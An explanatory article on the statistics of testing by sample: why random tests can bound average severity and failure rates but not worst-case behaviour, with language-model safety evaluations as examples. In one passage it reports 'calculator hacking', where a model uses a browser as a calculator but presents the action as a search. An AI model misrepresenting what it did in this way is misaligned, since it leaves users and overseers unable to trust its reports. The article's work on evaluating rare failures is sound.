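# Why guarantees about the worst case from samples differ from guarantees about the average

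## What a finite set of tests can and cannot show

Testing by sample means running a system on a limited number of cases and inferring how it will behave on the rest. Factory inspectors judge batches of parts this way, and AI developers do much the same before releasing a model. For any system scored on a scale from 0 to 1, a thousand randomly chosen tests are usually enough to estimate average performance to within a few hundredths. But if the tester knows nothing else about the system, those results don't limit how badly it might behave in the worst case.

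The difference matters most where uses vastly outnumber tests and a single bad outcome does serious harm. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can meet both conditions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use receive billions a day. A behaviour too rare to appear in the test set can therefore appear many times a day in public use. A good average does not rule this out. Developers train language models to minimise expected loss, an average over inputs, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) links that objective to very bad outputs on a small set of rare inputs.

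### Drawing the tests and scoring them

A distribution of uses assigns a probability to every possible use of a system. If 2 in every 100 requests to a chatbot are for medical advice, medical requests have a probability of 2%. Nobody can write down the whole distribution for a chatbot, but a developer with access to past traffic can sample from something close to it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this. The company picks user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations, deletes everything that came after each one, and has the unreleased model write the next reply.

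In an independent sample, every test case is drawn from the same fixed distribution, and no draw affects another. A thousand requests picked at random from a year's traffic come close to this, but a thousand consecutive messages from one user do not, because each message depends on the one before.

Random sampling justifies applying a test result to untested cases. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates a model's accuracy on the fixed list of questions in an AI benchmark from its accuracy across the larger population of similar questions. Uncertainty about accuracy on the larger population is greater because it includes the chance variation in which questions were chosen for the benchmark.

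The tester then gives each test result a severity, a number from 0 (harmless) to 1 (worst possible). How to assign it depends on the harm. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, measured how far replies degenerate into repetition. They took all the runs of two, three and four units of text in a reply, computed the fraction that were distinct for each length, and subtracted the product of the three fractions from 1. A reply that never repeats a run scores 0, and one that loops a single phrase scores close to 1. The tester can turn such a score into a yes-or-no result by setting a threshold, and might count every result of 0.9 or more as a failure.

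Many language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a harmless answer on one try and a harmful one on the next. Each test sample therefore has to include both a request and a reply. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) argues that safety evaluations have focused on finding bad inputs and neglected this randomness in the outputs, even though a "safe" model that rarely gives harmful replies would still give some at the scale of public use.

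### Two systems that usually pass the same tests

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 requests independently from expected use and runs them through two systems. System A always scores 0. On average, System B scores 1 on one request in 100,000 and 0 on the rest.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean severity | 0 | 0.00001 |
| Failure probability | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 99% quantile | 0 | 0 |
| Worst case under expected use | 0 | 1 |
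| Expected failures in 1,000 tests | 0 | 0.01 |
| Chance of passing all 1,000 tests | 100% | 99% |

The mean is the average severity over the whole distribution of uses. The failure probability is the chance that one randomly drawn use produces a failure. Both are 0.00001 for System B, because its severity is always either 0 or 1. A quantile is the smallest value that at least a given share of results do not exceed. System B's 99% quantile is 0, and so is its 99.999% quantile, but the quantile is 1 for any higher share. The worst case is the smallest value that severity exceeds with probability zero. The two systems' means differ by only 0.00001, while their worst cases differ by 1, the full length of the scale.

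These are all facts about the distribution, but the tester has only 1,000 results, which have their own average and their own highest value, the sample maximum. System B handles any one request without failure with probability 0.99999. Since the draws are independent, the chance of 1,000 passes in a row is 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. Noonan and Zhigljavsky (2022), in *Improving exploration strategies in large dimensions and rate of convergence*, give the general formula in their study of random search, which tries inputs at random to find the lowest point of a function. If a region has probability p, then n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The same formula applies to a tester looking for failures. The expected number of draws that land in the region is n times p, which is 0.01 for System B's failures.

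When System B passes, its record is identical to System A's. That record is excellent evidence about the mean, since the sample average is 0 and the true mean is 0.00001, but it is useless as evidence about the worst case, since the sample maximum is 0 and the true worst case is 1. In the other 1% of test runs, the tester nearly always sees exactly one failure. The sample average is then 0.001, still within a thousandth of the true mean, and the sample maximum is 1, which matches the true worst case.

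More tests would eventually reveal a failure in System B. By the same formula, a tester needs about 460,000 draws for a 99% chance of seeing at least one failure. But calculating that number requires knowing p, and a tester who already knew p would not need to run the tests.

Failure rates of this order are realistic. Williams and colleagues tracked "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents the action as a search. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did this in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies in real use, about 35 times System B's failure rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives about 1 in 200,000 messages as the lowest rate its method can be expected to measure. System B's rate is just above that limit, so a tester could measure it, but only with far more than 1,000 draws.

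### The worst input and the worst case under a distribution

The worst case in the table is the essential supremum, which *Essential Supremum*, by Weisstein and Rowland, describes as the proper generalisation of a maximum to functions of this kind. It ignores whatever happens on a set of measure zero, which for a distribution of uses is a set of inputs whose total probability is zero. "Worst case" could also mean the supremum, which is the worst result over every conceivable input, however unlikely.

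Suppose System A scores 1 on a single forty-character string that no user ever sends. The supremum of its score is then 1, but under expected use its essential supremum, mean, failure probability and quantiles are all still 0. No number of random draws from expected use will reveal this flaw.

Bovier gives the formula for the sample maximum in *Extreme values of random processes*. If F(x) is the probability that a single draw has severity x or less, then all n independent draws stay at or below x with probability F(x)ⁿ. If F(x) is even slightly less than 1, this probability shrinks towards zero as n grows, so some draw will eventually exceed x. If F(x) equals 1, the probability stays at 1 for every n. The sample maximum therefore climbs towards the essential supremum and, with probability 1, never exceeds it.

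How fast the sample maximum climbs depends on how much probability lies near the top. A lemma in *Sampling-Based Zero-Order Optimization Algorithms* (2025) bounds the expected gap between the sample maximum and the supremum, and the bound shrinks quickly only if inputs close to the worst one have a substantial share of the probability. For a system whose severities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the bound is about 0.001 after 1,000 tests. For System B, whose worst case is also 1, the bound after the same number of tests is 0.99, very close to the actual expected gap. For System A with its forbidden string, the bound stays at 1 for any number of tests.

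Tiny probabilities arise easily when an input has many parts that vary separately. For example, all the bad inputs might lie in a ball of radius 0.1 inside a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. By the volume formula that Noonan and Zhigljavsky use, the ball fills less than three ten-billionths of the cube. It takes about nine billion uniform draws to have a 90% chance of hitting the ball at least once.

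The essential supremum depends on both the system and the distribution of inputs. If someone publishes the forty-character string and users start to paste it in, System A's worst case under expected use goes from 0 to 1, even though the system hasn't changed. Eshra and colleagues also treat the failure probability as a property of the model and the prompt distribution together, and their estimates varied substantially across prompt distributions. Williams and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their method, since old conversations can reveal only the failures they provoke, and a new model may have abilities that nobody was yet trying to use.

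In some fields, low numbers are bad. An engineer may care about the smallest safety margin, or a buyer about the shortest battery life. Lototsky (2024) notes in *Extreme Values* that the minimum of a set of numbers is minus the maximum of the same numbers with their signs reversed, so it is enough to study one of the two. Any upper bound on the highest severity can therefore be restated as a lower bound on the lowest margin.

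### What a guarantee consists of

A statistical guarantee consists of a bound, a confidence level and a set of assumptions. After 1,000 tests without a failure, for instance, a tester can state with 95% confidence that the system fails in at most about 0.3% of uses, assuming that the tests were an independent sample of those uses. The statement loses its meaning if any part is missing. Without the assumptions, for example, "at most 0.3%" could refer to any population of uses.

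The confidence level describes the procedure that produced the bound. As NIST's *What are confidence intervals?* explains, a level of 95% means that if testers sampled the same population many times and computed a new interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. A one-sided interval, the usual kind in safety work, gives only one limit, either upper or lower. The tester can choose the level before collecting data, as control engineers often do. In *Probabilistic robustness analysis*, for example, Tempo, Bai and Dabbene fix an accuracy and a confidence in advance, then derive how many samples are enough to achieve them.

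This definition lets us check any proposed rule, such as the rule that the true worst case is no higher than the sample maximum. That rule is always right for System A, but for System B it is right only when the 1,000 tests include a failure, which happens in 1% of test runs. A tester who doesn't know which system is being tested can therefore claim at most 1% confidence in the rule, and even less if the system might have rarer failures than System B.

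Extra knowledge can justify a bound on the worst case. Suppose the tester had good reason to believe that any system of this type that fails at all fails in at least 1% of uses. A system that can fail would then pass 1,000 independent tests with probability at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, about 1 in 23,000, so a clean record would be strong evidence that the worst case under expected use is 0. The data are the same 1,000 zeros as before, so the bound comes from the added assumption and is only as trustworthy as the reasons for believing it.

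A guarantee is distribution-free if it holds whatever distribution the tests are drawn from. Independent sampling is enough for a distribution-free bound on the mean severity or on the failure probability. A useful upper limit on severity itself requires a further assumption, such as one about how rare failures can be or how similar the results of similar inputs are.

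## Why an average can be bounded when a maximum cannot

A single result can't change the average of many scores between 0 and 1 by much. If one of 1,000 test results changes from 0 to 1, the sample average rises by 0.001, but the sample maximum can rise from 0 to 1. Likewise, moving one thousandth of the true probability from severity 0 to severity 1 raises the true mean by 0.001, but it can raise the true worst case from 0 to 1. The guarantee for averages and the impossibility result for maxima both follow from this difference.

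### Hoeffding's inequality

The best-known distribution-free guarantee for averages is Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Hoeffding's *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables* (1994) is a reprint of the original paper. Suppose a tester draws n results independently, each between 0 and 1, from a distribution with mean μ. Then, for any margin t greater than 0,

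P(|sample mean − μ| ≥ t) ≤ 2exp(−2nt²)

where exp(x) means e to the power x. The left side is the probability that the sample mean misses the true mean by t or more. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* also gives a one-sided version, which covers errors in a single direction and drops the factor of 2.

For a 95% interval, the tester sets the right side equal to 0.05 and solves for t, which gives t = √(ln 40 / (2n)). With n = 1,000, t is 0.043. A tester who sees an average severity of 0.12 in 1,000 independent tests can therefore state with 95% confidence that the mean is between 0.077 and 0.163.

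The formula doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution or the number of possible uses, so a thousand tests give the same margin of ±0.043 for a chatbot that answers a billion requests a day as for a crate of bolts. Halving the margin takes four times as many tests, and a margin of ±0.01 takes about 18,400. Increasing confidence is much easier. Going from 95% to 99.9% with 1,000 tests widens the margin only from ±0.043 to ±0.062.

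The proof relies on the limited influence of each result. For the sample mean of 1,000 tests to come out 0.043 too high, the results must exceed the mean by a total of 43, and no single result can contribute more than 1. When the draws are independent, results above and below the mean largely cancel, so a total of 43 in one direction is improbable. Four steps turn this into a formula:

1. Let S be the total by which the results exceed μ. The sample mean is too high by t or more exactly when S ≥ nt. For any positive number s, this is the same event as exp(sS) ≥ exp(snt).
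2. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative reaches a level c with probability at most its average divided by c. The probability of the event is therefore at most the average of exp(sS) divided by exp(snt).
3. Because the draws are independent, the average of exp(sS) is a product of n factors, one for each result. Because each result lies in an interval of length 1, each factor is at most exp(s²/8).
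4. The probability is therefore at most exp(ns²/8 − snt). This expression is smallest when s = 4t, where it equals exp(−2nt²).

The same steps work for a sample mean that is too low, and adding the two probabilities gives the factor of 2. The range of the scores matters only in step 3. If the scores ran from a to b instead of from 0 to 1, the margin would be proportional to b − a.

### Narrower margins for steadier systems

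Hoeffding's margin has to be wide enough for the most variable distribution on the scale, which puts half the results at 0 and half at 1. Most systems vary less than that. The usual measure of variability is the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, and on this scale it is never more than 0.5. Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2021), in *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples*, give an upper bound on the mean that Maurer and Pontil derived in 2009. It uses the standard deviation s of the sample:

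upper bound = sample mean + s√(2 ln(2/α) / n) + 7 ln(2/α) / (3(n − 1))

where 1 − α is the confidence level. Statisticians call this an empirical Bernstein bound. For 1,000 tests at 95% confidence, the one-sided Hoeffding margin is 0.039 whatever the results look like. The empirical Bernstein margin is 0.017 if the standard deviation is 0.1, and 0.009 if all the results are identical. It is the worse choice for very variable results, since it reaches 0.052 when the standard deviation is 0.5. The two margins are equal at a standard deviation of about 0.35.

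*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies both bounds to programs that learn by trial and error. The evaluator runs the trained program many times and computes a lower limit on its average score, since higher scores are better. If the scores vary little, the empirical Bernstein bound can give a much higher limit than the other.

The last term of the empirical Bernstein formula allows for failures too rare to have appeared in the tests. The textbook interval, which relies on averages of large samples being nearly normal, has no such term. Its margin is a multiple of s/√n. System B passes all 1,000 tests in 99% of test runs, and the sample standard deviation s is then 0, so the textbook upper bound on its mean severity is also 0, which is too low. A nominal 95% bound is therefore correct in only about 1% of test runs. In *Distribution-Free,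 Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) found the same weakness when they simulated a million samples for each of a range of distributions on the 0 to 1 scale. The textbook bound sometimes fell short of its stated confidence level, especially when the true mean was small and the sample was not large.

Newer methods treat the problem as a series of bets, as Jain, Hickernell and colleagues (2025) explain in *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo*. For each candidate mean m, a hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets, before each result arrives, on whether it will be above or below m. The gambler wins or loses in proportion to the result's distance from m and can never go into debt. If m is the true mean, no strategy has an expected profit, so the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20.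 Discarding every m for which the gambler reaches $20 leaves a 95% confidence set. The results don't have to be independent, as long as the expected value of each one, given the earlier ones, is the true mean.

The width of the interval depends on how well the gambler bets. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*, found a strategy whose intervals are valid at every sample size and become as narrow as the textbook ones in large independent samples. In their simulations of 99% intervals, once the sample was large enough, the strategy beat STaR-Bets, the leading earlier betting method, on every distribution they tried. For a system with a standard deviation of 0.1, the limiting formula gives a 95% margin of about ±0.006 after 1,000 tests, which is about a seventh of the Hoeffding margin.

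### Why no such bound exists for the worst case

Now suppose the tester wants an upper bound on the worst case. A rule takes the n results and returns a number U. The rule is valid if U is at least as high as the worst case with 95% confidence, whatever the distribution on the scale from 0 to 1. A rule that always returns 1 is valid, and the following proof shows that no valid rule can do much better.

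1. Take any distribution of severities and call it P. It could be System A's, which always gives 0. Choose a tiny probability p and build a second distribution, Q, which gives severity 1 with probability p and otherwise draws from P.
2. The worst case under Q is 1, however small p is. Since the rule is valid for every distribution, it can return a value below 1 in at most 5% of samples from Q.
3. With probability (1 − p)ⁿ, all n draws from Q come from the P part. When this happens, the sample looks exactly like a sample from P, so the rule returns a value below 1 just as often as it would under P.
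4. Let r be the probability that the rule returns a value below 1 when the results really do come from P. Steps 2 and 3 together give (1 − p)ⁿ × r ≤ 0.05.
5. This holds for every positive p. As p shrinks towards 0, (1 − p)ⁿ tends to 1, so r itself can be at most 0.05.

Because P could have been any distribution, the rule must return the trivial value 1 at least 95% of the time for every system, including one that never fails. With 1,000 tests and p at one in a million, (1 − p)ⁿ is 0.999. With a million tests, it is still 0.999 if p is one in a billion. Testing until the results look convincing doesn't help either, because as long as testing eventually stops, a small enough p makes it almost certain to stop before the first failure.

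The remaining 5% doesn't make the bound useful, because a tester could do as well without running any tests, by spinning a wheel that gives 0 one time in 20 and 1 the rest of the time. For any system, the wheel's number is at least as high as the worst case with 95% confidence, and no valid rule returns a value below 1 more often than the wheel does.

The same construction doesn't contradict Hoeffding's inequality, because adding probability p of severity 1 raises the mean by at most p. A rule that covers the mean of P therefore needs to raise its bound by at most p to cover the mean of Q too, and this increase vanishes as p shrinks. A rule for the worst case has to allow for the maximum rising to 1, however small p is.

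Step 2 works only if the tester considers Q possible. If we assume, as before, that any system that fails at all fails in at least 1% of uses, then p cannot shrink below 1% and step 5 does not follow. The proof also fails if we assume that similar inputs give similar results, because that rules out an isolated spike in severity.

### The sample maximum as a lower bound

Tests do give a lower bound on the worst case, because the probability that the sample maximum exceeds the worst case is zero. If the highest severity in 1,000 tests is 0.9, the worst case is at least 0.9. This bound holds whatever the shape of the distribution, and the draws don't have to be independent, as long as each one comes from the tested distribution.

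The true maximum may lie a little above the highest value seen, but reporting a slightly higher number to allow for this risks overshooting it. *Estimating the maximum* (Gum, Lipton and colleagues, 2005) proves this for random samples from a much larger dataset. If a method ever gives an estimate above the largest value in its sample, there is some other dataset on which it overshoots the true maximum with probability at least about 1/e, or 37%, when the sample is large. A tester who wants to keep that risk below 5% for every possible dataset can therefore do no better than report the sample maximum.

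When a chatbot chooses its words partly at random, one harmful reply proves that harmful replies are possible, but not that any particular request gets them often. The relevant quantity is the query risk, the chance that a given request gets a harmful reply. The highest query risk across all requests is another maximum, and the tester sees only individual replies, not the query risks themselves.

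*Distribution-free inference on the extremum of conditional expectations via classification* (Lei, 2023) develops one-sided bounds for quantities of this kind. The method uses the fact that the average risk of a group of requests can't exceed the highest risk in the group. The tester trains a predictor on half of the data to rank requests by risk, then uses the other half to measure how often the model fails on the requests that rank high.

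In a simplified version, the tester fixes a high-risk group before looking at the second half of the data. Suppose 100 requests from that half fall into the group, and 30 of them get harmful replies. Hoeffding's one-sided inequality then puts the group's average risk above 0.17 with 95% confidence, so at least one request has a query risk above 0.17. If a poor predictor was used to choose the group, the bound is weaker but still valid. Lei notes that there is no useful upper bound on the maximum risk without further assumptions, because a change confined to a tiny region can shift the maximum greatly while barely affecting the data.

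### When the maximum is easier to estimate than the average

Maxima are not always harder to estimate than averages. Suppose the tester knows that severities are spread evenly between 0 and some unknown endpoint θ. All n results stay below a level x with probability (x/θ)ⁿ, so the sample maximum falls short of θ by θ/(n + 1) on average, which is about 0.1% of θ after 1,000 tests. The tester could also estimate θ by doubling the sample average, since the mean is θ/2. The typical error of that estimate is θ/√(3n), which is about 1.8% of θ after 1,000 tests, or about 18 times as large.

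Under this assumption, ten times as many tests make the error of the sample maximum ten times smaller, but the error of the sample average only about three times smaller. Half the sample maximum is even a more accurate estimate of the mean than the sample average is.

If severities are known to be spread evenly between 0 and a worst case θ, the sample also gives an upper bound on θ. The highest severity in n tests falls below θ × 0.05^(1/n) with probability exactly 5%, so dividing it by 0.05^(1/n) gives a 95% upper bound on θ. For 1,000 tests, this bound is 0.3% above the highest severity seen.

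Allied analysts used similar reasoning in the Second World War to estimate German tank production from serial numbers. If the numbers run from 1 to an unknown total and the highest among ten captured tanks is 200, the standard estimate of the total is 219, which is 200 plus roughly the average gap between observed numbers. The method works because the factory numbered its tanks in sequence. If it had given one tank in a thousand a serial number in the millions, the ten captured tanks would almost certainly not have included one of them.

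For other distributions, *Beyond the Best* (2022) gives a formula for how fast the sample maximum approaches the worst case. Suppose the chance of a result within ε of the worst case is at least c × ε^β, for positive constants c and β. Then about (1/c) × ε^(−β) × ln 20 draws bring the sample maximum within ε of the worst case with 95% probability. An even spread from 0 to 1 has c = 1 and β = 1. β is larger when a result is severe only if several things go badly wrong at once. For example, if severity is the lowest of k independent scores, each spread evenly from 0 to 1, then β = k.

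| Severity | β | Draws to get within 0.01 of the worst case with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| One evenly spread score | 1 | 300 |
| The lower of two such scores | 2 | 30,000 |
| The lowest of three such scores | 3 | 3,000,000 |

At β = 2, the error of the sample maximum shrinks at the same rate as that of an average, in proportion to 1/√n. Above 2, it shrinks more slowly. The number of draws needed also depends on the constant c. System B has a probability of only 0.00001 near its worst case, so c is at most 0.00001, and by the formula the tester needs about 300,000 draws. To get an upper bound on the worst case from the formula, the tester has to know both c and β, which can't be determined from the test results. Adding a very small probability of severity 1 gives the distribution a new worst case with very little probability near it, and the sample will probably look the same.

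### When the average has no bound either

Averages are easy to bound from samples only when the scores have a known range. Suppose a tester measures the dollar cost of failures, which has no upper limit, and sees $0 in all 1,000 tests. The mean cost could still be $1 million if the system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The tester would have a 99.9% chance of not seeing that loss in 1,000 tests. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing $1,000 trillion gives the same mean and is even harder to find. A loss that is large and rare enough can produce any mean cost without appearing in the tests.

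Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved the general result in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*. Jain and colleagues list its three conditions on the set of distributions that the tester considers possible:

- every distribution in the set has a finite mean;
- every number is the mean of some distribution in the set;
- mixing any two distributions in the set gives another one in the set.

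Under these conditions, a confidence set that contains the true mean with probability at least 95% for every distribution also contains any other number with probability at least 95%, so it doesn't narrow down the mean. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) restates this result in terms of length, showing that any distribution-free interval for the mean of unbounded outcomes has infinite expected length. For outcomes that can't be negative, Bates and colleagues show that any valid 95% upper bound on the mean must be infinite in at least 95% of samples. This closely matches the result for the worst case, where any valid 95% upper bound must equal 1 in at least 95% of samples.

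The proof uses the same mixture. Given a distribution with mean m and any other number m′, we can mix in, with probability p, an outcome extreme enough to move the mean to m′. As p shrinks, the outcome has to become more extreme, but n draws still miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which tends to 1. Chen (2023) points out in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* that the argument also rules out upper bounds on several other quantities, including the variance and the highest point of the distribution, which is the worst case. When scores have no ceiling, no finite upper bound on any of these can hold with a fixed positive confidence level for every distribution.

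As Jain and colleagues explain, a known range removes the second condition. If all scores are between 0 and 1, their mean must be too. But the range has to be reasonably narrow to be useful. If the tester knows only that no failure can cost more than $1 billion, Hoeffding's margin after 1,000 tests is ±$43 million.

A known limit on how much the costs vary also makes it possible to bound the average. The tester needs a specific number for this limit, because knowing only that the variance is finite doesn't rule out the mixtures in the proof. If the standard deviation is at most σ, Chebyshev's inequality puts the average of 1,000 independent results within 0.14σ of the mean with 95% confidence, so a limit of $10,000 on the standard deviation gives a margin of about $1,400. Bates and colleagues use a related assumption, a limit on the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean. In simulations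 where they estimated this ratio from the sample, the resulting bounds were much looser than the textbook bound, but they reached the stated confidence level even for distributions with frequent extreme values, while the textbook bound fell far short of it. Estimating the ratio means the guarantee is no longer strict, since an unseen extreme value could change the ratio too.

A tester can also create a ceiling by counting every cost above $1 million as $1 million. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to the average of the capped costs, but it doesn't bound the average of the actual costs. The severity scale has the same effect if several kinds of harm share its top value. If a developer assigns severity 1 to both a leaked password and a fatal accident, the mean severity is easy to estimate, but a system that leaks passwords can have the same mean as one that kills people.

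### How far unseen probability can move each quantity

*A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (Learned-Miller and Thomas, 2019) describes a construction that lets us compare the mean and the worst case within a single distribution. Given a sample, the tester first limits how much probability could lie above each observed result. Of the many distributions that fit these limits, Learned-Miller and Thomas pick the one with the highest mean, which they call the conservative completion. It places all probability as far up the scale as the limits allow, with whatever could lie above the highest result placed at 1.

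An older method by the statistician T. W. Anderson, which Phan and colleagues describe, sets the limits by drawing a band of constant width around the sample's distribution. For a sample of 1,000 zeros, the band at 95% confidence allows just under 0.039 of the probability to lie above 0. The conservative completion moves all of that probability to 1, the largest possible value. The resulting distribution has a mean of just under 0.039, which is a useful upper bound on the mean, but its worst case is 1, so the method does not bound the worst case below 1.

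The same comparison applies to any quantity a tester might want to bound. The table gives the largest change that an unseen probability p can cause.

| Quantity | What the tester knows | Largest change | For p = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean severity | Scores are between 0 and 1 | p | 0.001 |
| Mean cost | Standard deviation is at most σ | About σ√p | About 0.03σ |
| Mean cost | The mean is finite | No limit | No limit |
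| Worst case | Scores are between 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first two rows, the change approaches zero as p does. More tests make it less likely that a given amount of probability has gone unseen, so they tighten the bound. In the last two rows, the change doesn't shrink with p, so no number of tests is enough to give a bound. Tail averages fall in between. For example, the average of the worst 1% of results can change by up to 100p, so bounding it takes more tests than bounding the mean but no further assumptions.

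For quantities in the last two rows, the tester needs an assumption that limits how much an unlikely outcome can change the quantity. Evidence for that assumption has to come from outside the test results, such as from how engineers built the system. Suppose a test produces 1,000 severities spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. They fit the even-spread assumption, and the rule for evenly spread results gives an upper bound of about 0.501 on the worst case. They fit equally well with a system that has the same even spread plus a 1 in 100,000 chance of severity 1. For that system, the bound is wrong in 99% of test runs.

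## What a clean test record proves about how often failures occur

Test results alone can't put a useful upper limit on severity, but they can put one on how often high severities occur. If the highest severity in 1,000 independent tests is 0.4, a tester can state with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of uses would score above 0.4. The results don't show whether those uses would score 0.41 or 1.

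### How often results exceed the highest one seen

Suppose severity varies continuously, so that ties have probability zero. Choose a small share α, such as 5%, and let x be the severity that exactly 5% of uses exceed. More than 5% of uses lie above the sample maximum only if the sample maximum is below x, which means that all n results fell below x. Each result does so with probability 1 − α, and the draws are independent, so

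P(probability above the sample maximum ≤ α) = 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

The result is distribution-free because the argument depends on the share of uses above x, not on the value of x. If ties are possible, as with yes-or-no results, the left side is at least as large as the right, so the guarantee still holds.

For a confidence level of 1 − δ, the tester needs (1 − α)ⁿ to be at most δ, which means

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − α))

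| Largest share allowed above the sample maximum | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% | Tests for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 135 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 69,075 |

Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate tenfold takes about ten times as many clean tests, while raising confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes only 2.3 times as many.

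The first entry in the table is known as the rule of 59. *No Regret Bound for Extreme Bandits* (Nishihara, Lopez-Paz and Bottou, 2016) applies the same calculation to the search for good training settings for a machine learning model. If developers try 59 settings at random, the best one is in the top 5% with probability at least 95%. But the top 5% depends on how the developers draw the settings. Values below 0.01 are rare if they draw a setting evenly between 0.001 and 1, but common if they draw its logarithm evenly. The rule holds for both methods, but the top 5% is different for each.

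After n tests, the share of uses with results above the sample maximum is on average 1/(n + 1), because one further result would be equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks. After 1,000 tests, this is about 0.1%. The 95% bound is three times as large because it must cover samples that happened to miss the worst results.

### The rule of three

If the tester fixes the definition of a failure in advance, a clean test record puts an upper bound on the probability of failure. A system with failure probability p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is about 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. For 1,000 clean tests, it gives 0.3%, and the exact formula gives 0.299%. At 99% confidence,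 the 3 becomes 4.6.

The failure probability can be far below the bound, so the bound is not an estimate of it. Systems A and B both get a bound of 0.3% when they pass 1,000 tests, but System A never fails and System B's failure probability is 0.001%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to tests that try to provoke harmful replies from AI models. AdvBench, a widely used test set, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful reply to any of them, the bound is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. The largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100 items, which gives a bound of 0.14%. None of the eight is large enough for a clean record to show a rate below 0.1%. A model that gives harmful replies to 1 in 1,000 such prompts has a 59% chance of a clean record on 520 prompts and a 12% chance on 2,100.

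The bound applies only to the population that the tester sampled. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sampled a model's replies to a single prompt, so their bounds cover the probability of a harmful reply to that prompt. They did this at two values of temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. They saw no harmful replies at 0.7 but four at 1.0. A clean record at the lower temperature is therefore no evidence about the same model and prompt at the higher one.

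Nazeri and colleagues use the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval, which reserves half of the permitted error for the lower limit. With no failures in n tests, the upper limit of the 95% interval is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or 0.37% for 1,000 tests. Two testers with identical clean records can therefore correctly report different upper limits, 0.30% from a one-sided interval and 0.37% from a two-sided one.

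### When some tests fail

Testers can still bound the failure probability after seeing failures. If the failure probability is p, the chance of at most m failures in n independent tests is the sum of the binomial probabilities for 0, 1, 2 and so on up to m:

B(n, p, m) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to m

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i tests fail. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this sum equals 0.05. With m = 0, only (1 − p)ⁿ remains, and the bound is the one for a clean record.

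| Failures in 1,000 tests | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.47% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.05% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.69% |

To plan a test, we need to go the other way, from the bound to the number of tests. Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, prove that a tester who allows up to m failures can show that the failure probability is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ, if

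n ≥ (1/ε) × (m + ln(1/δ) + √(2m ln(1/δ)))

The formula is simple but overestimates the number of tests needed. For ε = 5%, 95% confidence and one allowed failure, it gives 129 tests, while solving the binomial equation numerically gives 93.

The tester has to choose m before testing. Suppose a tester plans 59 tests with no failures allowed, sees one failure, and then extends the test to 93 because a 93-test plan allows one failure. A system that fails in exactly 5% of uses has a 4.8% chance of passing the first 59 tests without a failure, and a 2.6% chance of failing once in the first 59 and never in the next 34. Its total chance of passing is about 7.5%, so the procedure no longer has 95% confidence. Testing many candidate systems and reporting only the one that passed weakens the guarantee in a similar way.

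The tester also has to count failures and tests in the same unit. Kaur discusses Anthropic's published result for Claude 2, which gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The exact two-sided interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful. The interval therefore doesn't apply to the share of harmful replies, which is what matters to users.

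### Why low failure rates take fewer tests

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure probability is below 0.001 takes 2,995 clean tests. With Hoeffding's one-sided inequality, bringing the margin down to 0.001 takes about 1.5 million tests, or 500 times as many.

The difference comes from how much the number of failures varies by chance. In 3,000 tests, a system that fails 0.1% of the time has three failures on average and only a 5% chance of none, so it is fairly easy to distinguish from a system that never fails. In the same number of tests, systems that fail 50.0% and 50.1% of the time average 1,500 and 1,503 failures, but each count typically varies by about 27, so a difference of three is too small to distinguish them reliably.

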